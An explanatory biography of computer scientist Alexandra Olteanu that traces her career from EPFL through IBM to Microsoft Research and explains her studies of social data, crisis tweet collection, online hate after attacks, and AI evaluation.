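# Alexandra Olteanu: career and research from EPFL to Microsoft Research

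## Who is Alexandra Olteanu, and what positions has she held?

Alexandra Olteanu is a computer scientist who studies what researchers can and cannot learn from data about people, and how AI developers evaluate their systems. She is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in Montréal, where she works on Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics (FATE), and an associate industry member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Her Microsoft Research staff biography lists two current themes in her work. One is rigour in AI, meaning clear concepts and sound measurement and evaluation. The other is human agency, which she approaches through anthropomorphic systems, those that look or behave like people.

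Olteanu's research had a different emphasis some years ago. According to an older version of Microsoft Research's page *Alexandra Olteanu*, she was interested in how biased data and limited methods restrict what anyone can learn from the traces people leave online. Many of the problems she studied involved hate speech, racial discrimination, climate change and disaster relief. A few terms from that work recur throughout her career and help explain the positions she has held.

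Social data are digital traces produced by or about people, such as posts, searches and links between users. People rarely leave these traces for research. Someone who posts about a flooded street wants to warn the neighbours, and a scholar who later counts such posts has to consider the people who never posted.

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and agencies use information technology during disasters and emergencies. Researchers in this field are interested in social media because witnesses post from the scene as events unfold. In the conference tutorial *Social Media Analysis for Situation Awareness during Crises*, Burel, Kejriwal and Khare argue that such posts give first responders and humanitarian organisations information they would not otherwise have, which can help them mobilise resources.

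A search for messages about a disaster can be narrow or broad, and researchers measure the result by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of collected messages that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant messages that are collected. Suppose a river floods a town and people post 1,000 messages about it. A researcher searches for the word "flood" and gets 500 messages, of which 400 are about this flood and 100 use the word in another sense, such as a flood of complaints. Precision is 400 out of 500, or 80%, and recall is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. If the researcher also searches for the town's name, the combined results might be 1,500 messages, 750 of them relevant, which would raise recall to 75% and lower precision to 50%. In practice, recall is much harder to measure than precision, and researchers have to estimate it because nobody has the full set of relevant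 messages.

Both measures depend on the researcher having defined "relevant" well. That is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept the researcher wants to measure. For example, a study might measure online hatred by counting posts that contain slurs. Even an accurate count could miss hatred expressed in polite language and include posts that repeat a slur to condemn it. The same concern applies to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, and much of Olteanu's later work addresses it.

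### Posts and dates

| Post | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral researcher, EPFL | Lausanne | From 2012 or earlier; thesis defence on 22 January 2016 |
| Social Good Fellow, IBM Research | T.J. Watson Research Center, New York | After the doctorate, until about the middle of 2018 |
| Microsoft Research, FATE group (now principal researcher) | Montréal, with New York as a second affiliation in 2019 | Most probably since the second half of 2018 |
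| Associate industry member, Mila (unpaid) | Montréal | Alongside the Microsoft post; starting date uncertain |

Her training before EPFL is hard to establish. Microsoft's biographies go back only as far as her doctorate, though the company credits her with experience at universities and research labs in six countries. A 2012 journal article, written with Florin Pop, Ciprian Dobre and Valentin Cristea, may come from earlier work. It covers rescheduling tasks in large distributed systems, in which many computers share a job, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it as her earliest journal paper. Her personal website, which she no longer keeps up to date, lists only her publications from EPFL onwards and omits the article, so she probably did the work before she arrived there. Co-authorship is poor evidence for a degree, however, and naming a university based on it would be a guess.

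At EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, her adviser was Karl Aberer, and the two were publishing together by 2012. Her thesis, *Probing the Limits of Social Data* (Olteanu, 2016), dealt with biases in online social data and in the methods for collecting and using it. Two of its examiners, Carlos Castillo and Emre Kıcıman, became regular co-authors and later held conference posts alongside her. Her papers from these years can be confused with those of Alexandra-Mihaela Olteanu, a different researcher who also worked at EPFL and published there on privacy with Jean-Pierre Hubaux.

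The fellowship that took her to the United States was part of a new "social good" programme, which IBM Research (2016) presented in the month she defended her thesis. The programme would pair students and scholars with IBM scientists and partner organisations to work on large social problems. The fellowship was a job, and Olteanu lists IBM as a former employer in a disclosure of interests she later wrote for ACM FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing systems. Her starting month is uncertain, but she was there by 2017, when Microsoft Research listed her under IBM Research on a workshop's programme committee. She seems to have still been there in early 2018, based on SWDM's *Organizers*, the committee list of a workshop on disasters and the social web.

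Olteanu most likely moved from IBM to Microsoft in the second half of 2018. She gave IBM as her affiliation on a paper for a June 2018 conference, and ACM FAccT's page for the January 2019 conference in Atlanta lists her at "Microsoft Research Montreal". Neither date is a firm limit, since authors settle their affiliations some weeks before a paper appears and organisers sometimes correct a committee list afterwards. She had moved by July 2019 at the latest, when she gave Microsoft Research in both New York and Montréal as her affiliation on a review article. A preprint she wrote with six IBM colleagues came out in August 2018, but it does little to narrow the range, because joint papers often appear after one of the authors has left.

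Microsoft was expanding in Montréal at this time. On 18 September 2018, Microsoft (2018) announced that its lab there would hire more researchers and move to Mile-Ex, the neighbourhood where the city's AI organisations were gathering. Until then, the company had described the lab's work mainly as teaching machines to read, think and communicate.

Olteanu helped found the lab's FATE team, but not the wider FATE group. Her entry in Mila's directory, *Alexandra Olteanu*, lists her as a founding member of "the FATE Montréal Team", while the French version calls her "co-fondatrice de l'équipe FATE" without naming the city. Microsoft's older biography describes her "joining the FATE group", so the group must already have existed. The Montréal team is a small part of that group. The team's staff page, Microsoft Research's *People*, lists two principal researchers, Olteanu and her frequent co-author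 Su Lin Blodgett.

The staff page is undated, and the team may have changed since. The committee list for ACM FAccT's June 2026 conference gives Blodgett's affiliation as Mila and Olteanu's as Microsoft Research Montréal. This is not enough to show that Blodgett has left Microsoft, but it does show that Olteanu was in her post in mid-2026. Mila's directory also lists Olteanu as a principal researcher at Microsoft, and as an associate industry member of Mila. That entry is undated, but a notice on the same page invites applications to a training programme until 21 November 2026, so Mila was probably still listing her in the months before that deadline.

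In her ACM FAccT disclosure, Olteanu describes her Mila membership as unpaid and says that Microsoft Research funds several projects she works on with Mila members. The membership is best understood as a way for the company lab and the academic institute, which are in the same city, to collaborate.

### Conference offices

Olteanu has held offices at three conferences. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences like these, which researchers run largely as volunteers. The International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM) covers social media research. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), called FAT* until just after its 2020 meeting, covers the social effects of computing systems. The Web Conference covers research on the web in general.

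Olteanu has had a modest role in running ICWSM. She was tutorial co-chair in 2018. In 2014, the two tutorial chairs "recruited tutorial presenters" for the teaching sessions that accompany the research talks (AAAI, 2014). She says she also served on the programme committee, which reviews submitted papers, every year from 2016 to 2019. This is a common form of service, and in 2014 the committee had 210 members and a further 54 at senior level. Neither Microsoft nor her website lists any other ICWSM office for her. She has been more prominent there as an author, with five papers between 2014 and 2020.

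Olteanu has been involved with FAccT since its first meeting in 2018, for which she was a reviewer. In 2019 she and Kıcıman were its tutorials chairs. According to ACM FAccT's 2026 call for volunteers, tutorials chairs run the whole tutorials programme, which includes issuing the call for proposals, choosing among them, scheduling the sessions and dealing with the presenters. The conference brings together lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists, and the tutorials are meant to introduce people to disciplines they do not know. Fernando Diaz, an earlier co-author of Olteanu's who was by then at the same Montréal lab, was one of the two programme chairs in 2019.

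She served longest on the steering committee, starting in 2018 by her own account. The committee represents the FAccT community's interests and decides substantive matters. For example, it approves locations and key personnel and can amend the conference's bylaws. Microsoft calls her the committee's longest-serving member. That is plausible for someone who joined at the outset, although FAccT's current list gives joining dates only for current members.

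She is no longer a member: the list that ACM FAccT published in the summer of 2026, which includes members who joined on 29 June, does not include her. It is less clear when she left. Members may serve two two-year terms, which would have taken her to 2022, but the conference's website showed her disclosure of interests alongside those of people who joined in late 2023. She may have stayed beyond the usual limit, or the conference may have left her statement up after she left, as it has done with at least one other former member.

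In 2019 she also co-organised a workshop on AI and democracy, funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), and another on fairness and related concerns in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. She has reviewed grant applications for the US National Science Foundation and declined payment for it.

In 2023 Olteanu was one of the inaugural co-chairs of the Web Conference's track on Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics on the Web. Each track handles one subject in the conference programme, and its chairs typically find reviewers for the submitted papers and recommend which to accept. The chairs of a new track also have to decide which topics it covers.

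Her most demanding role came a year later, when she was programme co-chair of FAccT 2024. The conference's executive committee selects the programme chairs, who oversee the review and selection of papers. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), in which later programme chairs explain their decisions, shows the scale of the work. They had a record 985 full papers, up from 812, and three changes of procedure: authors could now revise and resubmit a paper, everyone had to state how they had used generative AI, and the whole process moved to a new platform. Olteanu and her fellow chairs had fewer submissions in 2024, but the same basic duty of deciding what the field's main conference would publish.

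At FAccT in Montréal in June 2026, she and Castillo, who had examined her thesis, chaired the doctoral colloquium, where PhD students discuss their research with established scholars. She was also one of more than a hundred area chairs, who typically follow the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend a decision on each to the programme chairs.

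## What did she study as a doctoral researcher at EPFL?

In the abstract of her doctoral thesis, Olteanu argues that however large or detailed a collection of social data is, there are limits to what anyone can learn from it. She examined those limits through four case studies:

- how the climate news that gets attention on Twitter differs from the climate news in the mainstream media
- how much the posts about one crisis differ from the posts about another
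- how to collect posts about a crisis without missing most of them
- how far the success of a recommendation method depends on the people and products someone tests it on

Papers on all four appeared in 2014 and 2015. Her adviser, Karl Aberer, co-wrote the ones on climate news and on recommendations. The crisis work began during an internship at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where she worked with Carlos Castillo and Sarah Vieweg of the institute and Fernando Diaz of Microsoft Research. Castillo and Diaz had already published on extracting disaster information from social media in 2013, and Vieweg had written her doctoral thesis on what people post during emergencies.

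The thesis jury overlapped with this group. Its examiners were Castillo, Kıcıman and Anne-Marie Kermarrec. Kermarrec had written the recommendation study with Olteanu and Aberer. Pearl Pu Faltings presided over the jury.

### CrisisLex

Researchers who wanted tweets about a disaster usually picked a few keywords or hashtags and collected whatever matched. In *CrisisLex* (2014), Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues measured how much this practice missed. They used six disasters from 2012 and 2013: Hurricane Sandy, the Boston Marathon bombings, a tornado in Oklahoma, an explosion at a Texas fertiliser plant, and floods in Alberta and Queensland. For each disaster, they had one set of tweets that matched keywords chosen by experts and another set sent from the affected area, regardless of wording. Paid online workers then labelled about 10,000 tweets per disaster as related to it or not.

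The expert keywords had an average precision of 85% but a recall of only 33%. Recall ranged from 18% for the Queensland floods to 45% for the Oklahoma tornado. Collecting by location had low precision, since only 12% of the tweets sent from the affected areas were about the disaster.

The recall figure is an estimate because nobody could label every tweet when Twitter users could send up to 300,000 a minute. Olteanu and colleagues treated the relevant tweets in the location set as if they were all the relevant tweets, then counted how many contained the keywords. Few people attach coordinates to their tweets, so the 33% describes an unusual group of users who were close to the event, and recall for other users could be higher or lower.

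Nor could a researcher simply collect everything and sort it afterwards. Twitter's free live feed accepted at most 400 search terms and never returned more than 1% of all tweets, so an unrestricted search produced a random 1% sample of the whole site. The problem was therefore to find the best 400 terms for a disaster that had not happened yet. Olteanu and her co-authors looked for words that people use in many kinds of disaster, and built their list, or lexicon, in five steps:

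1. They took every word and two-word phrase that appeared in at least 0.5% of the labelled tweets.
2. For each disaster, they scored each term by how well it separated related tweets from unrelated ones. One of their measures compares how often the term occurs in the two groups. They then ranked the terms and used the rank as the score, from near 0 for the weakest term to 1 for the strongest.
3. They combined a term's scores from the different disasters into one.
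4. In some versions, crowd workers removed names of people, places and storms, and then words with no special link to disasters.
5. They kept the 400 best terms. In some versions they first dropped any term that mostly appeared alongside a higher-scoring one, because it would bring in few new tweets.

The third step makes the lexicon general. The combined score is the term's average score over the disasters in which it appears, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of those disasters, *n*:

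combined score = average score × 1 / (1 + e^(−n/2))

The factor is about 0.62 for a term that appears in one disaster, 0.82 for three and 0.92 for five. To take invented numbers, suppose "marathon" appears in one disaster with a score of 0.95, and "evacuate" appears in five with an average score of 0.70. The combined scores are 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.59 for "marathon" and 0.70 × 0.92 ≈ 0.65 for "evacuate", so the more general word moves ahead despite its lower average. The adjustment is fairly mild, though, and "marathon" would have stayed ahead if the average for "evacuate" had been below about 0.64.

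A general list will still miss words specific to an event, such as the name of a flooded town. To find them, Olteanu and colleagues used pseudo-relevance feedback, a technique from search engines. They ran the lexicon for the first three hours of a disaster, assumed that every tweet it caught was relevant, and added the terms that stood out in those tweets to the search. They selected hashtags in a separate step with a lower threshold, because a hashtag that is rare in the first hours may be common a day later. Adding hashtags alone gave some of the best results. A broad version of the lexicon worked well for finding the hashtags, and a more precise version worked well for the main search.

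They tested the method by building a lexicon from five disasters and trying it on the sixth, repeating this until each disaster had been the test case. Adding the most precise of four expanded lexicons to the expert keywords raised average recall from 33% to 56% and lowered precision from 85% to 61%. With the broadest of the four, recall rose to 74% and precision fell to 42%. If these averages held for a disaster with 1,000 relevant tweets, a search using only the expert keywords would return about 330 of them, along with 60 irrelevant ones. Adding the broadest lexicon would return 740 relevant tweets and roughly 1,000 irrelevant ones.

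That trade suits a researcher with software to filter the tweets better than a relief worker with a phone. The comparison also somewhat favors the lexicon, since the experts had used between 4 and 36 terms per disaster, and part of the gain may come from searching for more words. The lexicon helped most at the start of a disaster, when recall was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than with keywords, probably because people had not yet settled on hashtags.

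Somewhat unexpectedly, the fourth step, removing names by hand, lowered both precision and recall. Of the seven versions of the basic lexicon with the best balance between the two, six had no manual clean-up.

The keyword sets also had more tweets from news organisations and fewer from eyewitnesses than the location sets, probably because a journalist will write "Oklahoma tornado" while someone in its path may only write that the roof has gone. The lexicon came closer to the original mix of sources, but the difference was small. On the paper's measure of overlap, where 1 means an identical mix, keywords scored 0.984 and the four lexicons between 0.993 and 0.999. However, eyewitnesses are a small group, so even a modest shift in the overall mix can remove many of them.

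### Twenty-six crises

The six disasters in CrisisLex had all happened in English-speaking countries. The next study, *What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens* (Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo, 2015), compared 26 crises from around the world, including earthquakes in Italy and Guatemala, a nightclub fire in Brazil and a building collapse in Bangladesh. The study was a response to earlier work in the field, in which researchers tended to study one catastrophe and imply that their findings applied to others. Because each team used its own methods, nobody could compare the results.

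The tweets came from the Internet Archive's copy of Twitter's public 1% sample. Olteanu and colleagues searched it for keywords after the events, so they could include the first minutes of each one, which researchers generally miss if they start collecting once they hear of a disaster. Searching by keyword reintroduced the problem that CrisisLex was meant to reduce. They accepted this because earlier work had found that keyword and location searches return a similar mix of information types, but the problem is a reason to treat their figures for eyewitnesses with some caution.

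Crowd workers labelled about 1,000 tweets per crisis. They judged whether each tweet was informative, what type of information it contained and where that information came from. The workers were nearly always from the country concerned, so that they would recognise local places and dialect. Three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used.

To check the crowd workers' labels, two of the authors independently labelled 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The two authors' kappa was 0.80 for the type of information and 0.73 for its source. On the tweets where they agreed, which were presumably easier to label, their kappa with the crowd was similar, at 0.81 and 0.72. Over all 200 tweets, the crowd's kappa for the source was only 0.57 with one author and 0.63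 with the other. The workers' most common mistake about the source was to label an eyewitness as an outsider or a news outlet, so the true share of eyewitnesses may be higher than the reported one.

| Category | Average share of tweets | Lowest and highest crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of information** | | |
| Other useful information | 32% | 7% to 59% |
| Sympathy and emotional support | 20% | 3% to 52% |
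| Affected individuals | 20% | 5% to 57% |
| Donations and volunteering | 10% | 0% to 44% |
| Caution and advice | 10% | 0% to 34% |
| Infrastructure and utilities | 7% | 0% to 22% |
| **Source of information** | | |
| News media and blogs | 42% | 18% to 77% |
| Outsiders | 38% | 3% to 65% |
| Eyewitnesses | 9% | 0% to 54% |
| Government | 5% | 1% to 13% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4% | 0% to 17% |
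| Businesses | 2% | 0% to 9% |

The ranges matter more than the averages. Eyewitnesses wrote 54% of the tweets about the 2013 haze in Singapore, when smoke from fires covered the city, but none of those about the building collapse in Bangladesh. A researcher who had studied only one of these events would have been badly wrong about the other. Even two typhoons in the Philippines, a year apart, drew quite different tweets.

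Some patterns held across most of the crises. In 24 of the 26, warnings and advice were more common than usual when the disaster covered a wide area and less common when it was local. Warnings and sympathy usually came first, then news of victims and damage, and finally appeals for donations. The data cannot separate the effect of a disaster's cause from the effect of its area, because all the disasters caused by people were sudden and local, while nearly all the natural ones were widespread. Olteanu and her colleagues did not claim that their 26 crises represent all others, and they left out wars and political unrest.

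### Climate news and recommendations

In the other two case studies, Olteanu and her colleagues brought the same suspicion to different material. For *Comparing Events Coverage in Online News and Social Media* (2015), Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, including Nicholas Diakopoulos, a journalism scholar at the University of Maryland, examined whether Twitter is a fair guide to what is in the news. They compared coverage over 17 months of 2013 and 2014, taking news articles from GDELT, a database of worldwide news coverage, and tweets from the archived 1% sample. They looked for days when coverage of a climate topic rose well above its usual level for that month, then identified by hand the event that had caused each spike.

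Only 25 events caused a spike in both the news and Twitter, about a quarter of those in the news and a slightly smaller share of those on Twitter. Governments were behind more than half of the events in each. Disasters made up 20% of the news events but 7% of the Twitter events. The actions of individuals made up 4% of the news events and 14% of the Twitter events, and about half of those individuals were not rich, powerful or famous.

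The percentages are based on roughly a hundred events each for Twitter and the news, so the smaller ones represent only a handful of events. The study was also limited to English, and it measured how much people wrote about an event, which may differ from how much they read about it. Still, it gives a good reason not to use Twitter as a substitute for the news, or the news as a measure of what people on Twitter care about.

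The recommendation study is about products, not news or crises. A website can predict whether someone will like a film from the ratings of people who have rated other films similarly, a method called collaborative filtering, or from the ratings of that person's friends. Researchers had usually compared the two approaches on one or two datasets and reported a single average. In *Comparing the Predictive Capability of Social and Interest Affinity for Recommendations* (2014), Olteanu, Kermarrec and Aberer used six datasets from four review sites. They hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it from the rest.

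On average, collaborative filtering made smaller errors on all six. The friends method could make predictions in more cases on three of them, partly because it works for new users who have rated almost nothing. This advantage barely shows in a single average because new users contribute few ratings, even on sites where they are a large share of users.

The results also depended on what "friend" meant on each site. On Epinions and Ciao, where users link to reviewers whose opinions they trust, the friends method was about as accurate as user-based collaborative filtering. On Flixster and Douban, where the links are ordinary friendships, it was clearly worse, even for new users. Olteanu and her colleagues concluded that anyone who calls one method better should say for which users. Her later work on AI systems also dealt with what an evaluation can hide.

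### Later use of the crisis data

Other researchers have used the crisis datasets for more than ten years. CrisisLex, the project's website, opened in February 2014 and released both sets of labelled tweets that year. Alam, Sajjad and colleagues later merged them with other collections to create *CrisisBench*, matching labels that different teams had defined differently and removing duplicates. It has 166,100 tweets labelled for whether they are informative and 141,500 labelled by humanitarian category, and gives developers a common test for their software.

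In December 2025, the research project CREXDATA (2025) published a dataset for training software to detect weather emergencies, and listed both CrisisLex collections among its sources. Software labelled all of the almost 600,000 training examples, and people checked only the smaller test set. Work on large language models also cites the 2014 CrisisLex paper, including *CrisiText* (2025), on training such models to write warning messages, and *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025), although a citation alone is weak evidence of influence.

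It is much less clear that any of this research has helped people in a disaster. In *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis*, Lewis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 355 papers from 2020 to 2024 on language technology and crises. Only 26 described attempts to apply the technology to real situations, and the reviewers could not tell how many of those systems had been adopted by relief organisations.

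In the same review, 63 of the 91 papers presenting new datasets used only Twitter, now called X. Lewis and colleagues point out that the site's policies, costs and algorithms changed after its sale, that many users left, and that paywalls now make it hard to gather large amounts of data from real crises. They urge researchers to look to other platforms, such as TikTok, Telegram and Bluesky.

The labelled tweets from Olteanu's studies, about 60,000 from the six disasters and 28,000 from the 26 crises, are still usable because the files include their text. For the more than 200,000 other tweets in the 26-crisis study, CrisisLex's *Crisis Collections* provides only identification numbers, so a researcher has to retrieve the text from elsewhere. X is the obvious source, though the Internet Archive's copy of the 1% sample may be another.

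Her collection method is more vulnerable to changes at Twitter. The scoring formula would work on posts from any site, provided someone labels enough of them first, but the 400-term limit was specific to Twitter's old feed, and the expansion step needs live access during the first hours of a disaster. Olteanu and colleagues warned in 2014 that their results might need adapting if the limits changed. Charging for tweets would also change the balance between precision and recall. By their averages, a keyword search returns about 1.2 tweets for every relevant one, and the broadest lexicon about 2.4. When the data were free, researchers only had to filter out the extra tweets. A researcher who pays for each tweet would pay about twice as much per relevant one with the broadest lexicon, and might reasonably return to a short list of keywords even though it misses many eyewitnesses.

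## What did she work on at IBM, and how did the review of social data come about?

As a fellow in IBM's social good programme, Olteanu continued her research on social data, with new partners and a wider range of problems. An invited talk she gave in this period covered humanitarian crises, climate change, minority issues, hate speech and health. She and Kush Varshney, her main IBM collaborator, wrote about hate speech, how to score the software that detects it, and what companies should disclose when they sell AI services.

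She also kept working with people from her EPFL years. Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research worked with her on a study of what happens to people after an experience they post about. The two also wrote *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) with Castillo and Diaz. It is a long review of what can go wrong when researchers draw conclusions from such posts.

### The outcomes of personal experiences

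In *Distilling the Outcomes of Personal Experiences* (2017), Olteanu, Onur Varol and Kıcıman used social media posts to look for the consequences of experiences such as losing a job. People often post about an experience and keep posting afterwards. But its consequences are hard to identify, because people who have an experience usually differed from everyone else beforehand.

Suppose 30% of users who take up running later post about sleeping well, compared with 10% of other users. Running may have helped them sleep, but they may also have been more interested in their health to begin with.

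The study addressed this with propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person will have the experience, estimated from what the researcher knows about them beforehand, such as their earlier posts. The researcher then compares people who had the experience with people who had similar scores but didn't have it. Many users have about the same chance of taking up running, even though almost no two have the same posting history. If, among users with scores near 0.6, 30% of runners and 25% of non-runners post about sleeping well, running might explain a gap of 5 points in that group, far less than the original 20.

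This only corrects for differences that show up in the data. Someone who starts running on a doctor's advice but never mentions the doctor will look like any other new runner. In the 2019 review, Olteanu and colleagues describe other weaknesses of such studies and cite this one among their examples. Researchers find people who have lost a job by searching for statements like "I was fired", but some people never mention losing a job, and some statements are untrue. The results can also depend on how researchers choose the comparison group.

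### Hate speech after extremist attacks

*The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2018) examines whether attacks change how much hate speech people post, and of what kind. Olteanu and Varshney wrote it with Castillo, by then at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, and Jeremy Boy of UN Global Pulse, a United Nations initiative on uses of data. They compared a week after an attack with how the same week might have looked without one.

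They chose 13 attacks from March 2016 to June 2017 in which Arabs or Muslims were the perpetrators or the victims. They classed eight as Islamist terrorism, including the Brussels bombings, the attack on a Berlin Christmas market and the Manchester Arena bombing. They classed the other five as Islamophobic, including the shootings at a Quebec City mosque and the attack at Finsbury Park in London.

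The posts covered 19 months and came from a 10% sample of all public tweets and from Reddit's search service. As with CrisisLex, the researchers started with a short list of search terms (91) and added terms that were common in the posts they found. They also added 163 terms from an existing list of hateful and offensive language. They collected 107 million tweets and 45 million Reddit comments.

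Much of this material was not hateful, because the researchers had searched broadly and also wanted posts that defended Muslims or criticised hatred. Crowd workers judged 48% of the Twitter terms and 32% of the Reddit terms to be hostile. They labelled each term by its most likely use, so a post containing "kill all muslims" counted as promoting violence even if its writer was quoting the phrase to condemn it. The study therefore measured the use of certain phrases, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to hatred.

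To estimate what people would have posted without an attack, Olteanu and colleagues used a statistical model to forecast the daily count of each term for the following seven days. The model drew on:

- counts of the same term in the 11 weeks before the attack
- counts of the same term in two other 12-week periods, usually one starting 23 weeks earlier and one covering the same dates a year before
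- general measures of activity that the attacks did not seem to affect, such as the number of news articles worldwide and the number of tweets containing the word "news"

They then added up the differences between the actual and forecast counts and divided the total by the forecast:

relative effect = 100 × (actual posts − forecast posts) / forecast posts

The table gives the average effects after Islamist attacks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

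| Type of speech | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against Muslims | +3.0% (1.7 to 4.4) | +2.9% (2.4 to 3.3) |
| Speech promoting violence against Muslims and Arabs, or intimidating them | +10.1% (1.4 to 18.9) | +6.2% (3.9 to 8.4) |
| Speech countering hatred | +1.8% (0.7 to 3.0) | +2.9% (2.4 to 3.4) |

These percentages are smaller than the real changes. The researchers added 1,000 to every daily count before forecasting, because forecasts for rare terms could otherwise fall below zero. If a term appeared in 200 posts a day instead of an expected 100, its use doubled, but the calculation gives an increase of 100 out of 1,100, or about 9%. The direction of each effect is therefore more informative than its size, and a gap between the effects on two types of speech may partly reflect how common their terms are.

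Violent and intimidating speech clearly rose more than hate speech overall on Reddit. It probably did on Twitter too, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

The Islamophobic attacks had no such consistent effect. Violent and intimidating terms rose on both sites after the Finsbury Park attack and fell on both after a shooting in Olathe, Kansas. Averaged over all five attacks, these terms increased on Reddit but not on Twitter, though five attacks are too few to show why the sites differed.

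Some of the attacks were also too close together for a clean comparison. The Portland train attack, which the researchers classed as Islamophobic, came four days after the Manchester bombing, so their seven-day windows overlap. Both were included despite a rule to keep only the attack with more victims when two fell in the same week.

The forecasts have a similar problem. The Brussels bombings and the Westminster attack both took place on 22 March, a year apart. According to the paper's description of the method, the forecast of what would have happened without each attack used data from the week after the other. If the model gave those weeks much weight, its forecasts of hateful posts would have been too high, and the estimated effects of both attacks too low.

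Olteanu and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched mainly for English terms, although several attacks took place in countries where most people speak another language. They collected the posts afterwards, when the sites had already removed some of the worst ones, so they trusted the increases they found more than the decreases.

However, they went further than their evidence when they wrote that it showed concerns about a "positive feedback loop" between violence and online hatred were well-founded. A loop would require hateful posts to also lead to more violence, and the study did not test that. The study does give fairly good evidence that Islamist attacks were followed by more hostile posts about Muslims than would otherwise have appeared, at least for a week and in English.

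### Scores that hide errors

Olteanu also studied how to evaluate the software that websites use to detect hate speech. Developers usually judge such software by measures like precision and recall, which they calculate in the same way whatever the software is meant to detect. In *The Limits of Abstract Evaluation Metrics*, a two-page conference paper, Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney (2017) questioned whether these measures reflect what matters to the people who use the software. They found that people's opinions of the results could vary with their own characteristics even when precision stayed the same.

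Two programs can have the same precision even if one's mistakes do more harm. In an invented example, each program flags 100 posts as hateful and is right about 80 of them, so both have a precision of 80%. The first program's 20 mistakes are crude jokes between football fans, while the second's are posts by Muslims describing abuse they have received. If a website used the second program and deleted every flagged post, it would delete posts by the people the program was meant to protect.

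The obvious remedy is to ask people how much each kind of error matters to them. *How do you feel?* (2023), which cites the paper, did this for hate speech detection. It measured how people valued a program's correct and incorrect decisions, then used those values to choose between programs and to decide when a human should take over. Whose values should count is still an open question, and a hard one if people disagree about the same results.

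### Declarations for AI services

Someone who buys an AI service may not know which score the supplier used. In *FactSheets*, Hind, Mehta and colleagues (2018) proposed that suppliers publish a standard document about each service. The seven authors, all from IBM, included Olteanu and Varshney. They borrowed the idea from other industries, where a manufacturer can issue a "supplier's declaration of conformity", a signed statement that a product meets a standard, with details of the tests behind it. The first version of the paper used that name for the documents, and "FactSheets" came later.

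Other researchers had already proposed similar documents for datasets. Hind and colleagues wanted one for the finished service because that is what the customer uses, and a service may combine several models. A program that translates speech, for instance, has to recognise the words, translate them and read out the result. The program may not work well even if each part does in its own tests.

The proposed form has questions about the service's purpose, the origin of its data and models, its performance, its safety and its security. For example, the supplier has to justify its choice of performance measures, say whether it checked each dataset for bias, and list uses for which the service is unsuitable. The paper includes completed forms for two fictitious services, one that verifies fingerprints and one that finds trending topics on social media.

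The scheme was to be voluntary, and suppliers would do their own testing. Hind and colleagues expected competition and peer pressure to lead most companies to join, as had happened with Energy Star labels for efficient appliances. They thought compulsory outside testing could hold back a young industry, and that probably only the highest-stakes services would need it.

The weak point is that a supplier could choose flattering tests. The paper said that the choice of measures and test conditions should not be left to the supplier, but it also noted that many of the tests had no agreed standards. Its form also accepted "Proprietary" as an answer. Without agreed standards, a customer could learn a good deal from one declaration and still have trouble comparing it with a competitor's.

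### The review of social data

The review began as a tutorial at ICWSM in 2016, and a preprint followed the same year. Another tutorial took place in 2017 at KDD, a data mining conference. According to Olteanu's website, she taught revised versions with Kıcıman and Castillo at three more conferences in 2018. The finished article appeared in July 2019, with Diaz as the fourth author. Its statement of contributions credits Olteanu with the idea for the review and the initial writing.

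Olteanu and colleagues based the review on other people's research, most of which was not about bias, rather than on new experiments. They organized the evidence so that researchers could check their own work against it.

The review starts with the researcher's goal. Some researchers study a platform itself, for example to improve its search engine. Others use the platform to learn about the outside world, such as how a disease is spreading. The second goal is more demanding because the researcher has to use data from people on the platform to learn about people who are not on it.

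The next step is to ask whether the study's conclusions are valid, and the review distinguishes three kinds of validity. Suppose a researcher wants to know from people's posts whether self-esteem rises with age:

- **Construct validity** is in doubt here because confident language might reflect self-esteem, or it might just be how people write on that site.
- **Internal validity** is whether the analysis supports the conclusion. It would not if the software had learned to recognise self-esteem only in young people.
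- **External validity** is whether the finding holds elsewhere. The people who chose that site may be unlike everyone else.

The rest of the framework follows a study from the source of the data to the interpretation of the results and lists the biases that can enter at each stage. The authors use "bias" mainly in its statistical sense, to mean a systematic distortion that makes the data unrepresentative.

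| Stage | Example from the review |
|---|---|
| Who uses the platform | Men and city dwellers were over-represented on Twitter |
| What people report | About 75% of check-ins on Foursquare, an app for sharing one's location, did not match people's real movements |
| How the platform works | When Facebook made its reply box smaller, people wrote shorter replies and sent them more often |
| Collecting data | Searches by location may favour people in large cities |
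| Processing data | Software that cuts words to their stems treats the "leaves" of a tree and "leaving" as the same word |
| Analysing data | One reported trend turned out to come from a single pager that kept sending the same message |
| Interpreting results | The number of posts on a topic may not reflect how much people read about it |

Olteanu and her co-authors illustrate the framework with a hypothetical study in which a researcher counts writing errors in social media posts to estimate how common dyslexia is in different regions. The researcher wants to learn about the world beyond social media, so all three kinds of validity matter. Dyslexia does not always affect writing, so the researcher has to say which type the study can detect, and the error count has to pick up that type. Social media users may also be younger than the population as a whole.

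One bias can arise if a platform has a spell-checker that hides the errors. Another arises because people write more carefully on a job site than on an anonymous forum, whether or not they have dyslexia.

The researcher should not search for posts using words that people with dyslexia might misspell, because the search would miss the people the study is about. The researcher also should not correct spelling when cleaning the text, although this is a common step. A sample of writing by people known to have dyslexia would help to distinguish their errors from careless ones.

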